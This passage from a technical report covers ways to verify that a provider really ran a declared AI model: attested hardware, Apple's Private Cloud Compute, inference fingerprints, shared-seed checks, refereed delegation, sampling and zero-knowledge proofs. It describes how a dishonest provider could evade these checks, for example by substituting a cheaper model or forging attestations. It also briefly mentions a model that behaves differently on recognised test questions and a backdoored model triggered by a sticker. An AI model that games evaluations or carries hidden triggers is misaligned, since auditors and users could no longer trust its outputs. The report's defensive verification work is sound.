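3. Use. Another TEE fetches the audit's attestation from a public log, loads the provider's model and stops if the hash is not the expected one. With every answer the user gets an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and $R$.

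The audit's attestation amounts to a signature over all the parts:

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_{SK}\big(m \parallel H(M_q) \parallel H(AC) \parallel H(AD) \parallel R\big)$$

A user who receives a harmful answer can take its attestation to the regulator, and the provider can't claim that a different model produced the answer.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. The researchers tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation, and compared it with the same model outside an enclave.

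| | Processor, in the enclave | Processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge-test accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running a language model in the CPU enclave tested by Schnabl and colleagues cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens took some 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Their paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this ratio matches the CPU without an enclave. Most of the gap comes from running the model without a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by a tenth and roughly doubled the price, because it needed a larger machine. The researchers expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, and the 2026 measurements suggest that the cost would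 be lower still.

The preparation step lets a provider deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, a weakness that faster hardware won't fix. The attestation proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. Their scores on the prototype's knowledge test were 7.5 points apart, though the compressed model also had a shorter context. Compression could plausibly also change how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

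Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several vendors' TEEs and let each user choose which attestation to trust. This improves integrity but weakens secrecy, because every TEE holds the weights and the questions, and breaking any one of them exposes both. The attested score is also only as informative as the benchmark. If a model recognises test questions and behaves differently on them, its score will still receive a valid attestation.

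### Private Cloud Compute and its public log

Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to answer AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone encrypts each request to particular servers, and only to those whose attested measurements appear in a public, append-only log of software releases. The list of approved code is therefore the same for everybody, and Apple can't serve one person a special release without entering it where others can find it.

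Apple also publishes the software images for researchers to inspect, but it allows itself up to 90 days to do so after a release enters the log. Phones may therefore accept a release for weeks before any outsider has examined it. The nodes have no remote shell, and they discard the storage keys at every restart. Before a node gets its certificate, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, seals the server and checks it again on arrival. The accounting firm EY examined this process for the year to April 2026 and judged Apple's controls effective, but it gave no opinion on the integrity of the AI services that run on the nodes.

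In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it has less control over the hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. A public ledger records every Google machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation must rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. Apple also says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It treats everything from firmware to application as software it must publish, and Google Cloud describes an open-source host system the two companies engineered together. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

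Outsiders have tested the older service on Apple's own hardware. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the Mac and iPhone software that contacts PCC. The software used the published protocol, and the answers they received didn't depend on earlier requests, as Apple's privacy promise implies. But they couldn't match the published source code to the shipped binaries. Apple releases only part of the source, nobody outside can compile it into an identical binary, and the binaries lack the function names that would make them easier to read. A phone can confirm that a node runs the logged binary, but checking that the binary does what the source describes requires working through machine code.

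Researchers found one case where Apple's running Private Cloud Compute (PCC) service seems to differ from its published source code. Each request carries a long-lived token showing that the device may use PCC, and in the published code the node verifies the token's signature. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the service still answered, so the check doesn't appear to be active. Some "one-time" tokens also worked between two and five times. None of this exposed anyone's requests, because an attacker would still need a valid one-time token and would gain only access to the service. Apple clarified its documentation and left the checks as they were.

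### The 2025 attacks on memory buses

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on the memory bus, the connection between a server's processor and its memory. All three need physical access to the server.

| Attack | What fell | Memory type | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Secrecy and integrity of SGX memory; SEV-SNP's attestation | DDR4 | About $50 |
| WireTap | Secrecy of SGX memory | DDR4 | About $500 to $1,000 |
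| TEE.fail | Secret keys in TDX and SEV-SNP; attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |

Battering RAM requires only brief access, and no software or firmware update can fix the weakness, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. Its discoverers were concerned about rogue cloud employees, police and tampering during shipment. WireTap lets an attacker read protected memory but not change it, as *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, the backbone of network security* (2025) reported. TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on current servers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that the stolen attestation keys let an attacker run AI workloads without TEE protection while the attestation still looks genuine. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating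 system's kernel and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

The chip makers replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new work doesn't change Intel's earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations, and describes the damage as a loss of confidentiality. That description is too narrow when the exposed secret is an attestation key, because whoever holds the key can sign any measurement and the verifier's checks will pass.

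The replies are consistent with what the companies had promised, because confidential computing's threat models have always excluded physical attacks, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The exclusion may be acceptable to a company that rents cloud servers and worries about remote intruders. It is much harder to accept when a provider uses attestation to prove its own honesty, because the provider may own the servers and have unlimited physical access to them. An insurer that relies on such a provider's attestations is assuming that the provider won't carry out a physical attack that costs less than $1,000.

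Apple's threat model for PCC includes attackers with physical access. A key from a privately bought server should fail a check against the ledger of Google's machines, which doesn't list that server. An insider could still attack a listed machine, but PCC hides who sent each request and lets only a small group of nodes decrypt it, so the insider couldn't target a particular user. This protects privacy better than integrity, because a compromised node could still return false answers to anyone whose request reached it.

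Some attacks on trusted hardware don't require physical access. In 2026 researchers showed that a malicious cloud host could forge AMD's attestation reports through a flaw called Fabricked, according to Tom's Hardware. Unlike physical attacks, this one falls within AMD's threat model, which treats the firmware that the host controls as untrusted.

### Approved code can still misbehave

Even when a TEE is unbroken, attestation certifies only which binary is running, so the verifier must trust the vendor about how that binary behaves. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) points out that verifiers rarely care which exact program is running and instead want to know whether it follows some policy, such as deleting a photograph after use. The paper describes cryptography as "not suitable for certifying behavior" and proposes that a trusted virtual machine examine the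 programs it runs and attest to their properties.

Husain and Nguyen built a small demonstration of the problem, with Apple's image service as the model. A client accepts a workload $B$ if its attestation is valid and its measurement is in the log $L$:

$$\mathrm{accept}(B) = \mathrm{valid}\big(m(B)\big) \wedge \big(m(B) \in L\big)$$

This rule does not refer to what $B$ does with the photograph. The researchers wrote two servers that resize and re-encode a photograph, and entered both in the log. The first keeps nothing, while the second also performs one training step on a 64 by 64 version of the photograph and saves part of the gradient, the list of adjustments that the step would make to a model's weights. For 27 public-domain photographs, both servers passed every check and returned byte-for-byte identical JPEGs. When the researchers removed the second server's measurement from the log,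 the client rejected that server, so the checks were working.

The saved gradient was enough to rebuild the small picture. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel $x_j$ by a weight $W_j$ and adds a constant, the bias $b$. If $\ell$ is the error that training tries to reduce, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}\, x_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_j = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial W_j}{\partial \ell / \partial b}$$

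Suppose three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the bias gradient is 0.4. The server saves 0.08, 0.20 and 0.36, and dividing each by 0.4 gives the pixels back. A 64 by 64 colour picture has 12,288 values, or 48 kilobytes. The largest error in any rebuilt value was $6 \times 10^{-8}$, from rounding. In repeated runs, the extra work added at most 2.1 milliseconds to the median response, too little for an ordinary user to notice.

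This was a simulation, so it doesn't show what Apple does in practice. It used an ordinary signing key in place of the secure hardware and none of Apple's servers or software, and Husain and Nguyen say they don't claim that Apple trains on these photographs. Exact reconstruction also requires that each gradient come from a single picture and that every neuron in the first layer take every pixel as input. If the server had saved only a gradient averaged over many pictures, a simple division would no longer recover any one of them.

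The researchers approved the misbehaving server themselves, so it was bound to pass the acceptance test. A real log lets outsiders inspect a release and warn others, and a client could insist on one particular measurement that a reviewer had cleared. But the assurance would then come from the reviewer's reading of the program, and attestation would only confirm that the node runs that program. The demonstration is more useful for showing that comparing outputs wouldn't have helped and that the incriminating file is small enough to overlook.

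Some vendors offer to attest to more than identity. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison (2025) said that EQTYLab's software adds proof of "governance, correctness, and computation" to a TEE's attestation for about 10 per cent more computing. The talk describes certificates for the data, code and location of each step. These would make a useful record, but they only identify what ran, and the talk offers no test of the claim about correctness.

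Husain and Nguyen recommend limiting what the program can do. If the image workload has no permanent storage and no outbound connection except its reply, it has nowhere to keep a gradient, and a reviewer can check those permissions more easily than every calculation. Apple's nodes already do this in part by discarding their storage keys at restart and letting only predefined logs and metrics leave. However, such limits do little to ensure that an answer is correct. A damage model trained to ignore any crack next to a blue sticker needs no disk or network, and its weights will match the hash that the insurer approved.

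## Checking inference by recomputation and fingerprints

An insurer with its own copy of the damage model can check a provider's estimate without trusted hardware by running the model again on the same photograph and comparing the answers. This test is decisive for most software, because the same program gives the same output for the same input. But a language model on a busy server can produce different text from the same input, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that the provider cheated.

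### Why honest runs disagree

The rounding that makes training hard to reproduce also affects inference. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, for example, the order of the additions changes the sum of 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

$$(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00, \qquad 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01$$

Rounding removes the small numbers when they are added one at a time, but not when they are added together first. The 16-bit format bf16, which many providers use, is even less precise than this, with between two and three decimal digits.

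A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. If the tokens "400" and "450" have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit of a score can decide which one the model writes, and everything after it may change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that this effect is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where tiny early differences grow into different chains of thought.

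Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changes in server load as the main reason the same prompt can give different outputs. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors, whose units finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines, called kernels, split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The insurer's estimate can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a 235-billion-parameter model gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its highest-scoring token. A different type or number of GPUs can also change the order of the sums.

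### Making inference repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which split each sum the same way regardless of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs with these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In one test, 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but only one in deterministic mode.

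Deterministic mode is slower because the kernels can no longer adapt to the batch. SGLang's deterministic mode took 34.35 per cent longer on average with its two faster attention kernels, or about 26 per cent lower throughput. LMSYS reports a slowdown of 61.5 per cent for the original version. The loss can be larger when only some requests in a batch need determinism. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one such request in a batch of 11 cut the whole batch's throughput by 56 per cent.

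Later designs try to avoid this slowdown. *LLM-42* generates tokens with ordinary kernels, checks them deterministically, and redoes any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) keeps optimised kernels but controls the shape of the computations they receive. It reports 15 to 324 per cent higher throughput than batch-invariant inference. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8 per cent extra latency for specially written kernels on one generation of NVIDIA GPUs. The developers measured their own systems against different baselines, so these results don't show that determinism now generally adds only 2 per cent to latency.

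The deterministic modes may also not be fully deterministic. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, how the server divides long prompts, and its reuse of earlier work, and found logit mismatches in both SGLang's deterministic mode and the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another popular serving program. A small mismatch need not change the text, but it would break any check that compares hashes of the logits.

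A verifier can check an answer without generating it again by feeding the complete answer into the model and computing the scores at every position at once, which is called prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of generation. But prefill and generation can add numbers in different orders, so the verifier's scores may not exactly match the provider's even when the provider is honest. Most methods therefore allow small differences and test whether the observed ones are too large.

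### Tests that need only text

A customer who sees only a service's answers can compare them statistically with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test that sends the same prompts to both and compares the two sets of answers character by character or token by token. The test measures the difference using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero if the two distributions of answers are the same.

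Partial substitution is hard to detect this way. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest answers and $Q$ that of a cheaper model's. If the provider sends a fraction $q$ of requests to the cheaper model, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\ (1-q)P + qQ\big) = q \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(P, Q)$$

If a provider swaps the model on only a fraction $q$ of requests, the signal shrinks in proportion to $q$, and the number of samples needed to detect the swap grows roughly as $1/q^2$. If a customer needs 200 answers to detect a swap on every request, they need about 20,000 to detect a swap on one request in ten.

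Quantised models, which use compressed weights, are hard to detect because they behave so much like the originals. Another method, the rank-based uniformity test, compares each answer from the service with a set of answers, typically 100, from a local copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, its answers should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the local ones. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test's inventors found that it could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from uncompressed ones. The test also requires more than text, since the tester must run the local copy and read its scores.

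A provider can also adjust its output to pass a check. A verifier with the weights can compute an answer's cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the text is under the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider running a quantised model can tune the temperature until the average cross-entropy of its output matches that of the declared model's output. Detection then fell almost to chance.

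### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of intermediate values called activations, which contain far more evidence of what it computed than its text does. A provider could save the activations so that a verifier with the weights could recompute and compare them, but the files would be enormous. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces the activations to a short fingerprint.

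For Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer has 4,096 activations per token. TOPLOC works as follows:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider selects the 128 largest activations. Rounding disturbs these less than small ones, which can vanish entirely when two nearly equal numbers cancel.
2. It finds a number $m$ for which the positions $i_1, \dots, i_{128}$ of these activations all leave different remainders on division by $m$. It then computes a polynomial $P$ that gives each activation's value at its remainder, $P(i_j \bmod m) = v_j$. The 128 coefficients and $m$ take up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the activations.
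3. The verifier runs the declared model over the prompt and answer, finds the 128 largest activations in its own run, and compares them with the values that the polynomial gives.

A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For bf16, the verifier rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average where the exponents agree.

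Honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels differed in at most 28 exponents, while runs in which the provider used another model differed in at least 125. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. The researchers reported no false alarms and no missed substitutions, but they had chosen the thresholds after looking at these error statistics. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, though the wide gap between 28 and 67 is reassuring.

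TOPLOC is much worse at detecting 8-bit inference. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and bf16 runs and suggest that reliable detection may require matching hardware and software. They also expect subtle fine-tuning to be harder to detect.

A provider can defeat the fingerprint by writing the answer with a cheap model and then running the declared model over the finished text. The activations are genuine because the declared model did process that text, but it didn't choose the words. An insurer could receive a cheap model's estimate of £4,000 with a valid fingerprint from the declared model. The provider still saves money, because processing existing text (prefill) costs less than generating it.

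*INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports using TOPLOC in a project that trained a model on text generated by untrusted computers. Validators could check fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the computers generated the text. They could reduce the checking further by sampling batches at random, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work.

SVIP, an earlier method, lets a verifier check an answer without running the whole model. A trusted party trains a small network to test whether a value computed from the model's activations fits the prompt. Ong and colleagues report that a check takes 5.6 milliseconds, compared with 81 for TOPLOC, but that SVIP accepts 3 per cent of false answers and rejects 4.41 per cent of honest ones. SVIP also depends on a secret that the provider might learn by posing as a customer.

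### Checking the choice of words with a shared seed

To detect text from a cheap model, the verifier also has to check how the provider chose each token. Karvonen and colleagues do this with Token-DiFR, which relies on the random seed. Much serving software chooses a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is noise. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the seed and the weights can recompute each choice. The verifier scores a returned token by the gap between the highest total and that token's total.

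Suppose that $T = 1$ and the model is choosing between three repair estimates:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.00 | 0.52 | 5.52 | 0.02 |
| 450 | 4.90 | 0.64 | 5.54 | 0 |
| 4000 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 4.84 |

If the verifier expects "450", rounding could plausibly explain an answer of "400", but not "4000". In the researchers' tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens from honest runs matched exactly. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

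Karvonen and colleagues also developed Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed activations and needs no seed. They tested both methods on three models, with about a million tokens for each configuration and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent:

| Deviation | Tokens needed by Token-DiFR | Tokens needed by Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 300 | 2 to 4 |
| Stored context compressed to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4, or up to 20 with a noisier model |
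| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | Doesn't check this |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, with matching hardware | Doesn't check this |

When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different GPU types, the basic Token-DiFR score could no longer reliably detect the temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three models. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored detection. With the same model, honest runs in HuggingFace's software deviated about as much as runs with an 8-bit stored context, so the researchers left them out of the main honest group. A provider using that software could therefore fail the test without cheating. The researchers let users decide which differences to accept, but the provider and customer would have to agree on these before an audit.

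Checking the sampling also catches unintentional errors. Anthropic disclosed a bug that for weeks had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts as a result. The activations for such text could be correct, so a check of the activations alone could miss the bug.

The customer should choose the seed, or at least prevent the provider from choosing it after seeing the possible answers. Otherwise the provider could try many seeds and return the answer it prefers, and every token would still pass the check. At temperature zero, the method needs no seed, because the noise disappears from the formula. But a dishonest provider could then run the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

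### Committing to a trace before the audit

With SVIP, the provider can answer customers with a cheaper model and use the declared model only when a verifier asks for evidence. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) requires the provider to commit to its evidence before the verifier asks for it.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features from one layer. It puts the records in a Merkle tree and sends the root with its answer. The verifier then picks random positions, and the provider has to reveal the records at those positions and prove that they belong to the tree. The verifier scores the revealed records against a public library of 96 test prompts and their expected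 features, without running the model.

The method rejected all 17 substitutes that Liu tested against three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the substitutes were models that Liu had fine-tuned to imitate the declared model's features, and the closest imitation scored 2.78 times the rejection threshold. The commitment added at most 2.1 per cent to processing time in batches of 32, but 18.5 per cent for single requests. Liu set the main threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so none of those runs could be a false alarm. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

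The commitment doesn't prove that the features came from the computation that wrote the answer. A provider can serve the cheap model's text and run the declared model alongside it to produce the trace. In Liu's test this took 97 per cent as long as honest service, which removes most of the financial motive. The small saving in time would not deter a provider that wants to change the estimate rather than save money.

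In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to activations throughout the model. It represents them as polynomials in several variables and combines the commitments in a tree. The client chooses the layers it expects to affect the answer most and asks for proofs of selected values, which it can check without a GPU. Arranging the data in several dimensions makes the polynomials much faster to compute. For 4,096 values, the time fell from 4.1 seconds with one variable to 0.125 seconds with two.

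For LLaMA2, the researchers report that the scheme added 0.97 per cent to inference time for the provider and 0.12 per cent for the client. They also report that it was up to 48 per cent more robust to tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needs a GPU for checking. The scheme requires published weights and a trusted party to generate its starting parameters. Its cryptography guarantees that a revealed value is the one the provider committed to, but not that the model produced it. The guarantee of detecting a wrong answer is statistical, because detection depends on which values the client happens to check.

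A verifier might also observe the hardware instead of the activations. An ordinary model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to generate a token, so a 7-billion-parameter substitute does about a tenth of the work of a 70-billion-parameter model. GPU counters or power meters could reveal this difference, but they could not distinguish two models with the same architecture and different weights. Readings from the provider's machine are also only as trustworthy as the software that reports them.

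### Settling a dispute between two operators

The insurer could also send the photograph to two independent operators that both have the model. If the operators agree, the insurer accepts the estimate. If one returns £400 and the other £450, the insurer has to find out which is wrong, ideally without running the model itself. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a procedure called refereed delegation for this purpose.

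A model's computation is a sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. Each operator hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation and sends the hashes to a referee, who can be the insurer. Suppose the hashes agree up to operation 613 and differ at 614. The referee looks only at operation 614:

- If the operators disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's published structure.
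- If they disagree about an input, such as a weight, the referee asks for a proof that it belongs to the committed model or matches an earlier output.
- If they agree on the inputs but report different outputs, the referee repeats that one operation.

For a long answer, the referee first finds the step where the operators' computations diverged, then the operation within that step. The researchers estimate checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The same procedure works for disputes over training.

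At least one operator has to be honest. If both are dishonest and return different estimates, the referee will expose one and accept the other's false result. If they collude and return the same false estimate, no dispute arises. The insurer therefore needs operators with separate owners, and preferably separate data centres.

The procedure also requires honest operators to get identical results on different hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions across GPU types. With RepOps, inference with Llama 3.1 8B took 98 per cent longer than with standard software on the same GPU. Because two operators each do the work, the total GPU time is almost four times that of one ordinary run. The tests used 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the 16-bit or 8-bit formats common in commercial services, so the overhead compared with those services could be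 higher still. RepOps guaranteed identical results only for models running on a single GPU, which excludes the largest models.

### How many answers to check

Checking every answer may cost too much, so a verifier can check a random sample. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of the answers is bad and that a check always recognises a bad answer. One random check picks a good answer with probability $1 - s$, and $k$ independent checks all pick good ones with probability $(1-s)^k$. The chance of catching at least one bad answer is therefore

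$$p = 1 - (1-s)^k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-s)}$$

For $s = 0.01$ and $p = 0.99$, this gives 458.2, or 459 checks.

| Share of bad answers | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so a large service needs only a small fraction of its answers checked. If checks detect only half of the bad answers they examine, $s$ in the formula becomes $s/2$, and the verifier needs 919 checks instead of 459.

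False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers, an honest provider has a 99 per cent chance of at least one alarm in 459 checks. The verifier would therefore have to count alarms instead of rejecting the provider at the first one. It should expect four or five alarms from an honest provider and about nine from a provider whose answers are bad 1 per cent of the time. The two counts vary enough to overlap, so the verifier couldn't confidently tell the providers apart. A fingerprint that looks accurate on one answer can still raise too many false alarms to detect rare cheating. Comparing deterministic runs exactly avoids most of these alarms.

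The formula also assumes that the provider can't predict or influence the sample, so the provider should commit to its answers and evidence before anyone draws it. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) considers a provider that derives the sample from its own data and can secretly retry until it gets a favourable one. The design draws 105 samples from each of three pools, which keeps the provider's chance of escaping detection below one in $2^{40}$ after $2^{64}$ attempts when half the work in a pool is bad.

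Sampling works well for catching a provider that cheats on many requests to save money, but it offers little protection against a single fraudulent estimate. If one estimate in 100,000 is false, 459 random checks have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it. An insurer would do better to recheck every estimate above a certain amount and sample the rest.

Penalties can make a low sampling rate effective, as in INTELLECT-2. If a provider saves 1p by cheating on an answer and the verifier checks one answer in 1,000, a penalty of more than £10 makes cheating unprofitable on average. This assumes the provider can't avoid the penalty by switching to a new account.

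### Customers of closed models

Most of these methods are of little use to customers of a closed model, whose weights only the provider and its partners hold. Song notes that fingerprints and seeded recomputation require the weights, the full context and the seed, which these customers lack. The full context may include a hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning. Refereed delegation fails too, because no independent second operator has the model.

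Text comparisons still work against resellers, since the customer can compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service. But they don't provide an independent standard for checking the official service itself. The customer could save answers on release day and compare them with later ones, but this would reveal only later changes, not a cheaper model substituted from the start.

A provider could let others check its inference without publishing its weights. For each release, it could publish a commitment to the weights, number format, hidden prompts and sampling rule, much as Song proposes. It could also let customers supply a seed, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend, and attach a fingerprint to each answer. An independent auditor with confidential access to the model could then replay a random sample of answers and publish the error rates. The auditor would need the hidden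 context as well as the weights, and would need to use the seed or another check on sampling to detect text from a cheaper model.

This arrangement would expose customers' prompts to the auditor, so an insurer would need permission to share a claimant's photograph or would have to limit the audit to test claims. Test claims protect privacy, but a provider that recognises them can run the proper model only on those claims. The auditor could keep real claims private by replaying them inside an attested TEE, but this again requires trusting the hardware. If the provider won't give anyone access to the weights, the remaining option is a cryptographic proof that hides them, which takes far more computation.

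## Cryptographic proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, an insurer can check that a committed model turned a claim into an estimate of £400, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write the check as

$$\mathrm{Verify}\big(A, x, y, \mathrm{Com}(W), \pi\big) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

Here $A$ is the model's public architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, $\mathrm{Com}(W)$ is the commitment to the weights and $\pi$ is the proof. The verifier accepts if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes $A$ output $y$ on input $x$.

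### From a model to a proof

The process has four stages:

1. Commitment. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, once for each model.
2. Translation. A compiler or engineer turns the network into constraints, which are equations that use only addition and multiplication. A neuron with weights 3 and 2, for example, becomes $3x_1 + 2x_2 - y = 0$.
3. Proof. The provider runs the model, records the intermediate values, and computes a proof that they satisfy every equation.
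4. Verification. The insurer checks the proof against the commitment, without the weights.

The equations use arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 101, for example, 131 and 30 are equal, so a dishonest prover could report 30 where the true sum was 131 and still satisfy the equation. The proof therefore also has to show that no value was large enough to wrap. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime near $2^{31}$ because numbers of that size make proving fast. But a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach $2^{29}$, about a quarter of the prime, so the system needs a bound for every step.

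### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, but checking a claimed product takes far fewer. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed a test for the claim $AB = C$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ and checks whether

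$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes three products of a matrix and a vector, or $3n^2$ multiplications. For $n = 4{,}096$, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion.

Suppose that

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. If the verifier picks $r = (2, 3)$, then $Br = (28, 38)$ and $A(Br) = (104, 236)$, but $Cr = (104, 239)$, so the verifier detects the error. If it picks $r = (2, 0)$, both sides equal $(38, 86)$ because the wrong entry is multiplied by zero, and the verifier misses the error. When each entry of $r$ is a random number modulo $p$, a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/p$. For a prime near $2^{31}$, that is about one in two billion.

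In this form the verifier has to read all three matrices, including the secret weights. Many proof systems therefore use a related method called the sumcheck protocol. The prover represents a table of hidden numbers as a polynomial and commits to it in a way that lets it later reveal the polynomial's value at a single point. Suppose it claims that four hidden numbers (2, 5, 3 and 8) add up to 18. The polynomial

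$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2 + 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

gives these four numbers when each variable is 0 or 1. The check then goes as follows:

1. The prover adds up $f$ over both values of $x_2$ and sends the result, $g_1(x_1) = 5 + 8x_1$. The verifier confirms that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 5 + 13 = 18$, picks a random number, say 4, and computes $g_1(4) = 37$.
2. The prover sends $g_2(x_2) = f(4, x_2) = 14 + 9x_2$. The verifier confirms that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 14 + 23 = 37$, picks another random number, say 10, and computes $g_2(10) = 104$.
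3. The prover opens its commitment at one point and shows that $f(4, 10) = 104$.

A prover that claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so after the verifier picks its random number, the prover must almost certainly make another false claim in the next step, and finally give a false value of $f$. Each extra step doubles the number of entries covered, so a table of a billion numbers takes 30 steps.

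In practice, the prover replaces this conversation with a transcript that anyone can check later. It derives each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far. The messages still reveal something about the hidden numbers, so a zero-knowledge system adds random masks to the messages. Sable leaves the masks out. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 such proofs, and intends Sable for open-weight models.

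### Why softmax and normalisation cost more

Freivalds' test works because matrix multiplication is linear, so a random mixture of the inputs gives the same mixture of the outputs. Some steps of a language model aren't linear. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores $z_i$ into positive shares that add up to one:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Since $e^{a+b}$ is not $e^a + e^b$, one random mixture can't test all the exponentials together. Normalisation, which divides the values in each layer by a square root to keep them to a standard size, has the same problem. Exponentials, divisions and square roots also can't be written directly in equations that allow only addition and multiplication.

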